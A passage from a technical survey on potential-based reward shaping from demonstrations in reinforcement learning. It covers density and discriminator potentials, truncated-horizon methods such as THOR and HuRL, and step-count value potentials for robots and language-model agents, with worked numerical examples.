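Here p₀ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much the function stretches the space around x. In one dimension, suppose the demonstrated positions have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The function z = (x − 0.5)/0.1 stretches every interval tenfold. At x = 0.5, z is 0 and the density is 0.399 × 10 ≈ 3.99. At x = 0.7, z is 2 and the density is 0.054 × 10 = 0.54.

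The flow in the thesis applies four such functions in a row. In each function, a neural network computes the shift and scale of every coordinate from the coordinates before it. This order makes the determinant a product of the scales, so exact densities take little computation.

Training raises log p(x) on the demonstrations. The loss printed in both the paper and the thesis omits the log p₀(z) term. As written, it would reward unlimited stretching, because it would not penalise values of z far from zero. The code presumably included the term.

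The potential is

Φ(s,a) = c log(p(s,a) + ε)

where c sets the scale and ε is a small constant that stops the logarithm from falling without limit. For data with a standard Gaussian distribution, c = 1 and ε = 0.001, it works out as follows:

| Standard deviations from the centre | log p | log(p + ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| 4 | −8.92 | −6.78 |
| 6 | −18.92 | −6.91 |
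| 10 | −50.92 | −6.91 |

Without ε, a robot ten standard deviations from the data would have a potential of about −51, and the reward for coming back would far outweigh a task reward of −1 per step. Including ε makes the potential practically flat beyond four standard deviations.

Recorded runs of the same task often lie close together, so the density has a narrow peak. To widen it, the loss also includes a penalty, η times the squared gradient of log p at the demonstrated points. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 0.1, minimising the full loss gives a model with a standard deviation of 0.16 when η = 0.01 and 0.45 when η = 1.

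### The output of a discriminator

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into imitation pairs of state and action. The discriminator, D, scores pairs and tries to score the demonstrated ones higher than the imitations. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti use the Wasserstein version, in which D maximises

average D(demonstrated) − average D(imitation) − η(‖∇D‖ − 1)²

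The program computes the last term at random points on the lines between demonstrated and imitation pairs. This term keeps the slope of D near 1 at those points, so a small change in the state or action changes the score only slightly. In the thesis, the potential is D(s,a) minus its average over the demonstrations, multiplied by a scale factor. Demonstrated pairs therefore have potentials near zero, and unfamiliar pairs usually have negative ones.

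The GAN finishes training before reinforcement learning starts, so the potential stays fixed, while GAIL's discriminator keeps changing with the agent. The potential also only has to guide exploration. The GAIL discriminator in *KlaskTron-IL* had to supply the reward, even though it classified single moments of play and may have distinguished expert from learner only by the size of their actions.

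The discriminator potential has a theoretical weakness of its own. If the generator becomes perfect, demonstrated and imitation pairs have the same distribution, and comparing them no longer gives D information about where the data lie. The potential then depends on when training stopped. In regions that neither the demonstrations nor the imitations reach, the loss doesn't constrain D, whereas the flow's density has to become small somewhere.

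### What the potential measures

Wu checked both potentials by adding Gaussian noise to the demonstrated pairs and plotting the average potential against the amount of noise. Both fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Where the curve is level, the potential doesn't guide the robot, so the robot has to move back towards the demonstrations by chance or by using its learned values.

The width of the steep part strongly affected learning. If it is too narrow, the potential varies only right beside the recordings, so it is itself sparse. If it is too wide, the slope is so gentle that errors in the Q-values can hide it. Wu recommends using this plot to set the scale and the smoothing before reinforcement learning begins, which takes no robot time. This worked for short tasks but not for long ones.

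A density over states and actions also mixes two kinds of information:

log p(s,a) = log p(s) + log p(a|s)

The first term measures how often the demonstrator was in the state, and the second how often the demonstrator chose that action there. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, model the expert in a standard way that gives the second term a precise meaning. Their "soft-optimal" expert chooses better actions exponentially more often, with probability exp[Q(s,a) − V(s)], where Q and V include a bonus for randomness. The second term, log p(a|s), is then exactly Q(s,a) − V(s).

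An ideal action potential would be Q(s,a) = V(s) + [Q(s,a) − V(s)]. With c = 1 and ignoring ε, the density potential matches the bracketed term for a soft-optimal expert but has log p(s) in place of V(s). It therefore ranks the actions within a state well, but treats the states where the demonstrator spent the most time as the most promising. If a person hovers above a hole for 50 steps and then inserts the peg in 5, the hovering states together get ten times as much probability as the insertion. Recordings that continue after success partly offset this by giving the goal a high density too.

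### Training with continuous actions

The arm's actions are lists of numbers, such as the velocities of the gripper, so the agent can't compare every action's Q-value. The method therefore uses TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with two critics. The actor is a network that outputs an action π(s), and the critics estimate Q-values. TD3 trusts the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. One round of training goes as follows:

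1. The robot acts, and the program stores the state, action, task reward and next state.
2. For a stored step, an older copy of the actor proposes the next action a′, with a little noise added.
3. The program computes the target y = r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γ min Q′(s′,a′), where the minimum is over older copies of the two critics.
4. Both critics move towards y.
5. Less often, the actor changes its parameters to raise Q(s,π(s)) + Φ(s,π(s)).

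Step 5 contains the action correction. The actor follows the gradient of the sum with respect to the action, so the potential must have a usable gradient, and both networks provide one. As with a table of values, Φ makes up most of the sum at first, so the actor starts by moving towards the demonstrated actions.

The thesis treats the task as endless. The robot receives −1 for each step outside the goal and 0 inside it, and the learning target includes the value of the next state even when time runs out. No state is terminal, so the problem of leftover potential at the end of an episode doesn't arise.

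Wu also starts the actor with behavioural cloning and includes demonstrated states in its later updates, so the demonstrations affect the shaped agents through more than the shaping potential. To separate these effects, the experiments include an agent that starts with behavioural cloning but receives no shaping.

### Comparison with a cloning loss

A more common way to combine demonstrations with TD3 is to keep the cloning loss throughout training. In the thesis, this actor in effect maximises

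λQ(s,π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a_demo‖²

where a larger λ gives more weight to the task and less to the demonstrations. The best policy for this objective depends on λ, even with a perfect critic.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple demonstration of the problem. The agent chooses a point in the plane, and its reward is minus the point's squared distance from the origin, so the best action is (0,0). The recorded actions scatter around (2,2). After 10,000 training steps with each of three cloning losses, the agent's action lay between (0,0) and (2,2).

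With the squared loss, the actor maximises −λa² − (a − 2)² along each coordinate, which gives the compromise a = 2/(1 + λ). This is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.18 for λ = 10, and more training doesn't change it.

If the agent uses the log density of the same recordings as a potential, Φ is −(a − 2)²/2 plus a constant. A fully trained critic outputs −a² − Φ, and adding Φ back leaves −a², which has its maximum at 0. A critic that has learned only a fraction f of these values doesn't fully cancel the potential, so the maximum is at 2(1 − f)/(1 + f). It moves from 2 when f is 0 to 0.67 when f is 0.5 and 0.11 when f is 0.9. Shaping thus acts like a cloning loss whose weight fades as the critic learns. The designer doesn't have to set a schedule for the fading, but the influence of the demonstrations disappears only if the critic becomes accurate.

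### Short tasks and deliberately bad demonstrations

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti tested the potentials on simulated peg insertion and pick-and-place with five random seeds. The version with the discriminator potential reached the goal with four of the five seeds.

The thesis reports a wider comparison on these tasks, with four seeds and suboptimal demonstrations from a handwritten program. A good policy finishes either task within 15 steps. TD3 alone failed on every seed, while cloning alone completed both tasks but took longer than necessary.

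The performance of the TD3 and cloning hybrid depended on λ, as expected from the calculation. With λ at 0.001 or below, the hybrid learned quickly but kept much of the demonstrator's slow behaviour. With λ = 0.1, it failed on three of four seeds in peg insertion. The shaped agents also failed on some seeds with some settings, but the runs that converged reached an optimal policy unless the potential's scale was too large.

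Wu also tried a Q-filter, which applies the cloning loss only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the actor's own. The filter should remove bad demonstrations, but it depends on the same imperfect critic and sometimes removed good ones too, which slowed learning. The final policy also still depended on λ.

A two-dimensional peg task tested bad demonstrations more directly. Some demonstrations lifted the peg much higher than necessary. Others crossed the optimal path and pushed the peg away from it, so the robot couldn't avoid them by taking another route. In the thesis, both shaped agents found the optimal path. The hybrid did not find it with λ = 0.0001, but using λ = 0.1 reduced its bias considerably. These results are good evidence that the action correction can work with neural networks and continuous actions, at least in a small task.

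The paper's version of the experiment compares shaping with GAIL and with the hybrid at two cloning weights, but its results are less clear. The text contradicts a figure caption on whether the hybrid with λ = 0.01 reached the optimum. GAIL also failed with good demonstrations, so its failure with bad ones is no evidence that they were the cause.

Shaping was slower than the hybrid in a simple reaching task with optimal demonstrations. The hybrid converged within 20,000 simulation steps and the shaped agents within 40,000. The agent that was only initialized by behavior cloning converged on three of four seeds, and plain TD3 converged on none within 80,000 steps. Wu concludes that shaping generally needs more experience than a hybrid loss, though much less than plain reinforcement learning. With good demonstrations, a designer would therefore have little reason to prefer shaping to the hybrid.

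### When the potential biases the policy

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti say their method is unbiased if the critic estimates Q-values well and the actor finds the action that maximises Q + Φ. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly. Wu et al. warn that the policy may end up in a local optimum.

The local optimum can arise even with a perfect critic, because the actor improves its current action in small steps rather than searching all actions, and the potential has already moved that action close to the demonstrated one. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side and the demonstrator took the longer way, every small change of direction may lower Q + Φ. The actor would then stay on the demonstrator's side, although Q + Φ is higher on the other side.

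Critic errors have a more direct effect, because the critic has to learn −Φ as well as the true value. Suppose a demonstrated action's potential is 5 higher than a better action's, and the critic has learned 90% of this difference. The remaining 0.5 favours the demonstrated action, so the agent chooses it if its true value is less than 0.5 below the other's.

Such errors matter more on long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, a 15-step solution has a value of about −14, and an extra step lowers it by 0.86, or 6%. A 40-step solution has a value of about −33, and an extra step lowers it by 0.67, or 2%. The critic therefore needs about three times the relative accuracy to detect a wasted step in the longer task.

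Wu's results on a simulated button-pressing task of more than 40 steps fit this explanation. Over eight seeds, the agent with the flow potential did not learn an optimal policy from suboptimal demonstrations. Even with optimal demonstrations, its final performance depended on the scale of the potential. When Wu reduced the scale linearly to zero during training, the policies improved significantly, so the potential had been affecting the learned policy despite the correction.

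Fading the potential solves the problem much as fading the advice does in PIES. But the designer must choose a schedule, which is the kind of tuning that shaping was supposed to avoid. The actor could also remain in a local optimum it reached earlier.

On a real Franka Emika arm, the method found a good policy in about 200 episodes, but its performance then got worse for a time. The invariance theorem covers only the optimal policy, so it doesn't rule out such a dip. The reward had a level of −0.5 in addition to the usual −1 and 0, which gave the arm slightly more guidance than a fully sparse task would. The experiment shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but it is weak evidence that the learned policy stays good.

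### Rewards from diffusion and flow-matching models

Robot researchers now often train policies with diffusion or flow matching, in which a model learns to turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. The trained model contains information about which actions the demonstrator preferred. Recent methods turn this information into a reward and mostly give it to the agent directly, rather than as a difference of potentials, which would preserve the optimal policy.

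In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) present EnergyFlow, a method that trains a network to assign an energy to each state and action, with lower energy for actions the expert prefers. For a soft-optimal expert, minus the energy equals the Q-value, up to a scale and an unknown constant for each state. The team used the energy to train agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks.

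The raw energy worked poorly as a reward. Performance levelled off early, which Ji and colleagues attribute to agents staying in common states instead of making progress. They then compared each action's energy with the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. This "centred" reward came close to a handwritten dense reward, and adding the sparse task reward gave the best results.

Ji and colleagues say that the centred reward depends on transitions between states, but their formula uses only the current state and action. In terms of values, the reward equals Q(s,a) minus the average Q of random actions, so it is high where a random action would be much worse than the expert's, as when a robot holds a part just above its slot. This may guide an arm towards the delicate stages of a task, but it could also encourage the arm to stay there. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a state-dependent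 offset can change the optimal policy. On the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, agents trained with the energy reward succeeded 95.3% of the time, which is good for a learned reward but only matches EnergyFlow's own imitation policy.

*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model of the demonstrated observations to detect when a robot hand is entering unfamiliar states. The model maps each observation to a point in a Gaussian distribution, and the anomaly score is that point's squared distance from the centre. The reward at each step is a standardised success reward minus the standardised logarithm of the anomaly score. A critic trained on this combined reward then adjusts the actions of an existing policy, whose parameters stay fixed.

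On four simulated hand tasks, GUARD succeeded 96% of the time, 21 percentage points more than the best alternative. With noise added to the dynamics, it succeeded 80% of the time, a 20-point advantage. On a real hand, it raised success rates by 40 points for rotating a screwdriver and 25 for reorienting it. But GUARD can reward a slow route through familiar states more than a fast route through unfamiliar ones. This may help a fixed policy that is unreliable away from its training data. An agent meant to improve on its demonstrations would do better if it were rewarded for the change in the score, because the score would then act as an ordinary state potential.

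Other recent work uses the idea more loosely. *FM-IRL* (2025) puts a flow-matching model of the expert inside an adversarial discriminator and uses the output as a reward. *Joint Energy Management and Coordinated AIGC Workload Scheduling for Distributed Data Centers* (2026) uses a diffusion model, without demonstrations, to generate extra rewards meant to resemble the environment's. It describes this model as a kind of potential function, and its argument for invariance rests on that analogy instead of an explicit difference of potentials.

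Xu and colleagues do have a precise connection to shaping, but they use it in the opposite direction from Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti. For a soft-optimal expert in a task of fixed length without discounting,

log p(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E is the average over possible next states. The log-probability of the expert's action is therefore already the true reward plus a shaping reward, with V as the potential. Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses a cloned policy to initialise both the agent and its reward before adversarial imitation begins. They prove that this can reduce the error caused by starting with a random reward, which explains why a cloned start alone usually helps so little. Since the method has no separate task reward, it would learn the goal implied by the demonstrations, including any systematic mistake.

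A diffusion policy could also supply a better potential than a density does. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses the gradients of a pretrained diffusion policy to recover the expert's soft Q-function. The gradients show how Q changes with the action, but they don't determine the value of each state, V(s). The density potential uses visit frequency in place of V(s).

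## The expert's value function as the potential

A density potential gives higher values to states where the demonstrator spent more time. If the recordings include the task reward, a designer can instead base the potential on the discounted reward that followed each state. If a demonstrator hovers above a hole for 50 steps, then inserts the peg in 5 and earns a reward of 1 on the last step, the return with γ = 0.99 is 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.58 from the first hovering state and 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 from the start of the insertion. This potential rises towards the goal however long the demonstrator hesitates.

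Monte Carlo regression trains a network to predict the discounted return that followed each recorded state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) at each recorded step. Both estimate Vᵉ, the value of the expert's policy, which equals the ideal potential V* only if the expert is optimal. Neither method has any data on states the expert never visited.

Ordinary shaping with Vᵉ preserves the optimal policy because Vᵉ is a fixed state potential, but the agent still has to learn about consequences far in the future. A good estimate of the value makes much of that learning unnecessary, and two groups of researchers have used it to shorten the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it considers. This can make learning much faster, but it gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved.

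### Looking k steps ahead

When the potential is V*, the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest expected shaped reward on the next step. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, asked how far ahead the agent must look when the estimate is wrong by up to ε. In their method, THOR, the agent maximises the shaped reward over the next k steps only. The potentials in between cancel, which leaves

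r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏVᵉ(sₖ₊₁) − Vᵉ(s₁)

The agent adds up k real rewards and uses the expert's value for everything after them. With k = 1, this is AggreVaTe, an earlier imitation method that picks the action that would be best if the expert took over right after it. With no limit on k, the method is ordinary shaping. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "horizon reduction" for any method that replaces the full return with an objective based on fixed-length segments.

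Suppose every demonstration in the two-route world took the long route. The estimate is exact on that route, but the network gives 0 to the two unseen states on the short route. Looking one or two steps ahead from S, the agent values the short route at 0 and the long one at 0.59. It must look three steps ahead (k = 3) to count the actual reward at the end of the short route, which is worth 0.81. With a smaller k, it takes the long route no matter how long it trains. Ordinary shaping with the same bad estimate would still leave the short route optimal.

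Sun and colleagues prove that an agent looking one step ahead can do worse than optimal by at least on the order of γε/(1 − γ). Their example uses costs instead of rewards and has two rows of states. Each step has a cost of 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, and the agent can choose either row for its next step. The estimated future cost is close to 0.5 for every state but slightly lower in the bottom row, so a one-step agent moves to the bottom row every time. With γ = 0.9, its total cost is 9, while an optimal agent's is 0.

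For a k-step agent, Sun and colleagues prove that the loss is at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), and their proof gives the constant as 2. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound shrinks quickly:

| Steps ahead, k | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

If the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, an error of 0.05 per state could make an agent that looks only one step ahead lose nearly all of that reward. With a longer horizon, the result depends less on the expert, but the agent has to work out which of a larger number of actions led to each reward, and the reward totals it learns from are noisier.

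Sun and colleagues compare worst cases, so their results do not support their conclusion that a k-step policy is guaranteed to outperform a one-step policy. If the value estimate already ranks the actions correctly, looking one step ahead is enough.

The theorem also assumes that one policy can be the best k-step plan from every state, which isn't always possible. For example, suppose the two-route world has an extra state just before S, and k = 3. The best plan from the extra state covers only two steps past S and takes the long route, while the best plan from S takes the short one. The proof works for an agent that completes each k-step plan before making the next.

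### Results with a learned estimate

Sun and colleagues tested a policy-gradient version of THOR, in which each action gets credit only for the shaped rewards of the next k steps. They trained an expert with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, recorded its runs, and used TD learning to estimate Vᵉ from them. The new agents used only this estimate. They tested the agents on seven simulated control problems, five with sparse rewards, and each result covers 25 random seeds.

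In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, agents with k > 1 did much better than the one-step agent. When the researchers cut the episodes to 200 steps, which made chance successes rarer, agents with k = 50 and k = 100 clearly outperformed TRPO without shaping. In Mountain Car, the one-step agent already had a good average. Sun and colleagues point out that k = 10 gave a much higher mean plus standard deviation, but that measure can also be higher because an agent is less consistent.

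On the four tasks with continuous actions, the one-step agent learned very little, probably because the recordings covered only a small part of the state space. Good results required a k of about 20% to 30% of the episode length. The researchers tuned only this parameter, but a designer would have to find it by experiment too.

Shaping over the full horizon also beat TRPO on the continuous tasks, so the expert's value can help without truncation. The paper's definition of the shaping reward includes γ, but its pseudo-code omits it. If the code used in the experiments also omitted it, even the full-horizon agents were learning a slightly different task.

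### A smaller discount instead of a cut-off

A lower discount factor shortens the horizon gradually. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with a heuristic h, their term for any guess at V*. Their method, HuRL, gives the agent the reward

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

and reduces its discount factor from γ to λγ. The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the heuristic disappears and the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0 it chooses each action by r + γh(s′) alone, just as THOR does with k = 1. In between, it in effect averages over all look-ahead lengths, with a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ on looking k steps ahead.

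With the estimate from the two-route example as h, the short route is worth 0.81λ² at S and the long route always 0.59:

| λ | Discount λγ | Short route | Long route | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | long |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | long |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.59 | short |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | short |

The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.85. Below that value, the demonstrator's detour is the correct solution to the agent's task.

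HuRL has the same optimal policies as the usual shaping reward, γh(s′) − h(s), combined with the lower discount λγ. Cheng and colleagues prefer HuRL's form because it keeps the values in the same range as the original task.

A small reduction in λ shortens the horizon a lot. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.95, the discount λγ is about 0.949 and the horizon is about 20 steps. The experience an agent needs can grow with the square of the horizon or faster, so the shorter horizon could greatly reduce it.

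### Regret and bias

To measure what this costs, Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss in the original task exactly into two parts. Write V for values in the original task, W for values in the reshaped one, and s₀ for the start state. For any policy π,

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Regret + Bias

Regret = λ[W*(s₀) − W^π(s₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [W*(s) − W^π(s)]

Bias = [V*(s₀) − W*(s₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [h(s′) − W*(s′)]

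The averages are over the states the agent visits, with later states weighted less. Regret measures how far the agent is from solving the reshaped task, and more training can reduce it to zero. Bias comes from solving the reshaped task instead of the original one. At λ = 0.5 in the two-route world, a fully trained agent takes the long route. Its regret is zero, so its whole loss is the bias, 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22.

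If h is within ε of V*, apart from a constant that doesn't matter, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35ε for λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε for λ = 0. It is very loose. At λ = 0, a fully trained agent makes the same choices as THOR with k = 1, for which the proof by Sun and colleagues gives a maximum loss of 198ε.

### When a pessimistic estimate helps

An estimate that is too high does a different kind of harm from one that is too low. Suppose S in the two-route world also leads to a dead end where the agent can stay forever without reward, and the network wrongly gives the dead end a value of 1.5. At λ = 0.9, HuRL gives the agent a reward of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.135 for each step there. With a discount of 0.81, this adds up to 0.71, more than the 0.66 for the short route, so the agent goes to the dead end and stays. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024)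 applies the HuRL framework to the same kind of error, where a vision-language model rewards an agent for an instruction it hasn't followed.

Cheng and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. They call a heuristic improvable if every state has an action with

r(s,a) + γ × average h(s′) ≥ h(s)

In other words, every state has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted h of the next state is at least h of the current state. The dead end violates this condition, since staying there gives 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is less than 1.5. The expert's true value function always satisfies the condition, even if the expert is poor, because the expert's own action meets it.

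With an improvable heuristic, the second part of the bias can't be positive, so the bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times a discounted sum of V* − h along the optimal policy's path. Values of h that are too low elsewhere do no harm. Some algorithms for learning from fixed data produce such heuristics by giving low values to actions the data doesn't support.

But pessimism is not enough if the demonstrator never showed the best route. The heuristic in the two-route example is already improvable, with exact values on the long route and zeros on the short one, and the agent still takes the long route at λ = 0.5. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee of nearly zero bias requires data from the states that the optimal policy visits, and recordings of a suboptimal expert may lack those states.

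A demonstrator's score is also a poor guide to how useful its value function will be. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared the values of a policy that moved at random with those of a short-sighted policy that earned more from the start state. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as V*. At λ = 0.5, HuRL found the optimal policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's.

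### Learning from logged data

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on four simulated robots with dense rewards: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid. They first trained an agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and saved 50 versions of its policy, from poor to good. They recorded about 500,000 steps from these policies and trained a network on them to predict returns by Monte Carlo regression. Most of the new agents also began with behavioural cloning on the same data. Each result covers 30 random seeds.

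HuRL learned much faster than SAC started from the same cloned policy, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution on Swimmer. Lowering the discount without a heuristic didn't help, so the learned values provided useful information. On Hopper, performance fell when λ was above 0.98, which is good evidence that the shorter horizon contributed to the faster learning.

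Ordinary shaping with the same learned values did worse than no shaping at all. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because it changes the scale of the rewards and values, to which SAC is sensitive, and doesn't let the agent use a shorter horizon. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because they tuned the learning rates for unshaped SAC and then λ for HuRL, but didn't tune anything specifically for ordinary shaping. Since full-horizon shaping helped TRPO in the THOR experiments, which included Hopper and Swimmer, the failure may be due more to SAC than to shaping.

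HuRL is supposed to raise λ to 1 during training, which would eventually remove the bias. But the settings that worked best kept λ practically constant, at 0.95 on Hopper and 0.99 on HalfCheetah. In a fifth task, a sparse-reward reaching problem with a handwritten heuristic, λ stayed at 0.5. Training in these three tasks never reached the original objective, so the claim that HuRL eventually solves the original task did not apply.

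The experiments don't support the theoretical case for pessimism either. Cheng and colleagues gave unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data, which improved the results slightly on HalfCheetah and made them worse on Swimmer and Humanoid. They note, however, that this simple method doesn't meet the condition in their theorem.

They also tried HuRL on 16 video games with image input, using values learned from 16 saved policies per game. With the same settings for every game, HuRL improved on the standard algorithm PPO in half of them and roughly matched it in most of the rest.

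### Counting the steps that remain

Some recent robot systems learn the expert's value without any recorded reward, by predicting how many steps remain until the goal. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to do this from demonstrations, and also to copy the demonstrated actions. If d(s) is the predicted number of remaining steps, the reward for practice is

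d(s) − d(s′)

This reward is the change in the demonstrator's value, because −d is the undiscounted value for a task with a reward of −1 per step. A frozen copy of the model computes the reward and, on real robots, also determines when the task is finished.

The reward omits γ, although the agent discounts its rewards with γ = 0.9. This leaves an extra (1 − γ)V(s′) at each step, where V = −d. Ghasemipour and colleagues use this term as the task reward, which they need because a shaping reward alone would make every policy equally good.

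The extra term favours states from which the demonstrator finishes quickly. Suppose the demonstrated path takes 10 more steps and d falls by 1 at each step. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5. A shortcut takes only 3 steps but passes through two unfamiliar states, for which the model predicts 20 remaining steps. The rewards are −10, 0 and 20, for a return of −10 + 0.81 × 20 = 6.2, so the agent prefers the longer path. If the model predicted 12 steps for those states instead, the shortcut would return 7.7 and the agent would prefer it.

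On real robot arms that push blocks around a table, the method raised the success rate from about 63% to about 88% after about 20 hours of practice, which added only 3% more episodes. In another experiment, robots that had learned only from blocks improved from 63% to 85% after practising with a banana for 8 hours. In a simple navigation task, agents came close to the optimal path although every demonstration took a detour through five waypoints, so an imperfect demonstrator doesn't always leave a lasting bias. But Ghasemipour and colleagues found that training past the peak can lower the success rate, and they suspect that the agent over-optimises the learned reward.

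Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (*ViVa*, 2025) move further from the potential form by adding a learned value directly to the reward at each step. Their value function estimates how long it will take to reach a goal image. They train it on human video and robot recordings, including failed attempts and recordings of other tasks. They acknowledge that the potential form would guarantee an unchanged optimal policy, but they found that it gave more variable returns. The agent learned faster in several simulated tasks, but any error in the value remains part of its objective.

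*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does keep the potential form. It trains a potential on successful runs, including time-reversed ones from an opposite task, such as closing a door instead of opening it. For a run of n steps, one candidate label for the state at step t was γⁿ⁻ᵗ, essentially the discounted value of reaching the goal. The researchers compared it with three others and chose the linear label t/n, probably because the discounted label gives a shaping reward of zero at every step of a successful run, whereas the linear one gives a positive reward at first.

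### Language-model agents

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the value of an existing policy to train a language model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The existing policy, μ, succeeded 65% of the time. Choudhury fitted a value function to its runs and trained a model to score actions by

(1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γV^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)]

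where Q is the value under the agent's current policy. The second part is a one-step shaped reward, so at α = 1 the method becomes AggreVaTe.

This blend doesn't preserve the optimal policy, because it adds the shaped reward to the finished Q-value instead of summing it over the whole run. In the two-route example, V^μ is 0 on the unseen short route. With α = 0.5, the short route scores 0.41 and the long one 0.59, leaving out V^μ(S), which is the same for both. The agent would take the short route only if α were below about 0.27.

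With α = 0.5, the trained agent succeeded 82% of the time, much more often than the policy that guided it. Without shaping, training was unstable, and the success rate fell to 32% before recovering. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shaping, because V^μ came from 70,000 runs while the unshaped scores came from 10,000. Choudhury says the extra data helped counter the noise.

Other work on language models treats the value potential more loosely. *TRACE* (2026) measures how much each tool call raises the probability that a frozen model gives the correct answer. It rewards that change and combines this reward with the usual score for the final answer. The values come from known answers instead of demonstrations. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential, based on the true value of a partial proof, that would rise while the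 proof is correct and collapse at the first error. Since the true value isn't available, the paper uses this potential as a model of what a good reward should look like and claims no guarantee from it.

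## Demonstrations that show states but not actions

A designer can estimate the expert's value function without knowing the expert's actions, which is useful because many recordings show only states. A video of a runner shows where the feet go but not how hard each muscle pulls, and a person who pushes an object across a table by hand issues no commands that a robot could repeat. Even when commands are recorded, they may be useless to a different body. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from states alone, gives the example of a slow robot that has to imitate a fast one, and notes that even robots of the same make can respond differently because of a fault, a low battery or a change in surface friction.

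A recording without actions still contains the order of the states and the time between them. Some methods recover the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. A potential over states doesn't need this step, because the agent learns by trial and error which of its actions raise the potential.

### A goal that moves with the demonstrator

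Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, turn a single recording into a series of goals. At each step, the agent sees its own state s together with a goal g, the state the demonstrator reached one step later in the recording. The potential is minus the distance between the two:

Φ(s,g) = −d(s,g)

The shaping reward is γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g), where g′ is the next goal. In the experiments, γ is 1 and d is the number of squares between two positions on a grid, horizontally plus vertically.

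Suppose the demonstrator walks right along the bottom edge and the agent is in step with it, so the agent's goal is one square to the right. If the agent moves right, the next goal is also one square away and the shaping reward is 0. If it moves up or left, the next goal is three squares away and the reward is −2. If it bumps into the bottom wall and stays put, the reward is −1. The agent thus learns which action the demonstrator took, although the recording doesn't include actions.

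An untrained agent misses most of its goals, so D-Shape uses hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as if the agent had been aiming for a different goal. After an episode, the program picks pairs of consecutive states that the agent visited, substitutes them for g and g′ in a stored step, and recomputes the shaping reward, leaving the task reward unchanged. It does this three times for each step, so the agent gets practice at reaching goals even when it never came near the demonstrated states.

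### Why the goal belongs in the state

Suppose the demonstrator walks along the bottom edge of a 20-by-20 grid and then up the right side. The sixth square of the bottom row has a potential of −1 at time 5, when the goal is next to it, and −16 at time 20, when the goal is 14 squares to the right and two squares up. If the state included only position, the potential of a given state would change over time. Including the goal in the state makes Φ a fixed function of the state, so the ordinary invariance theorem applies to the enlarged task.

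Wang and colleagues then prove that solving the enlarged task also solves the original one. The goal affects neither the task reward nor the effect of a move, so the best actions in a square are the same for every goal. A fully trained agent can follow any sequence of goals it met in training and still act optimally.

The theorem by Devlin and Kudenko on changing potentials would also cover a potential that depends on the clock. But without the goal in the state, the program couldn't relabel old steps with new goals. The relabelling itself does little harm to the guarantee. If the correct shaped values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,g), the Q-learning target with γ = 1 is

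r + Φ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g) + max [Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′,g′)]

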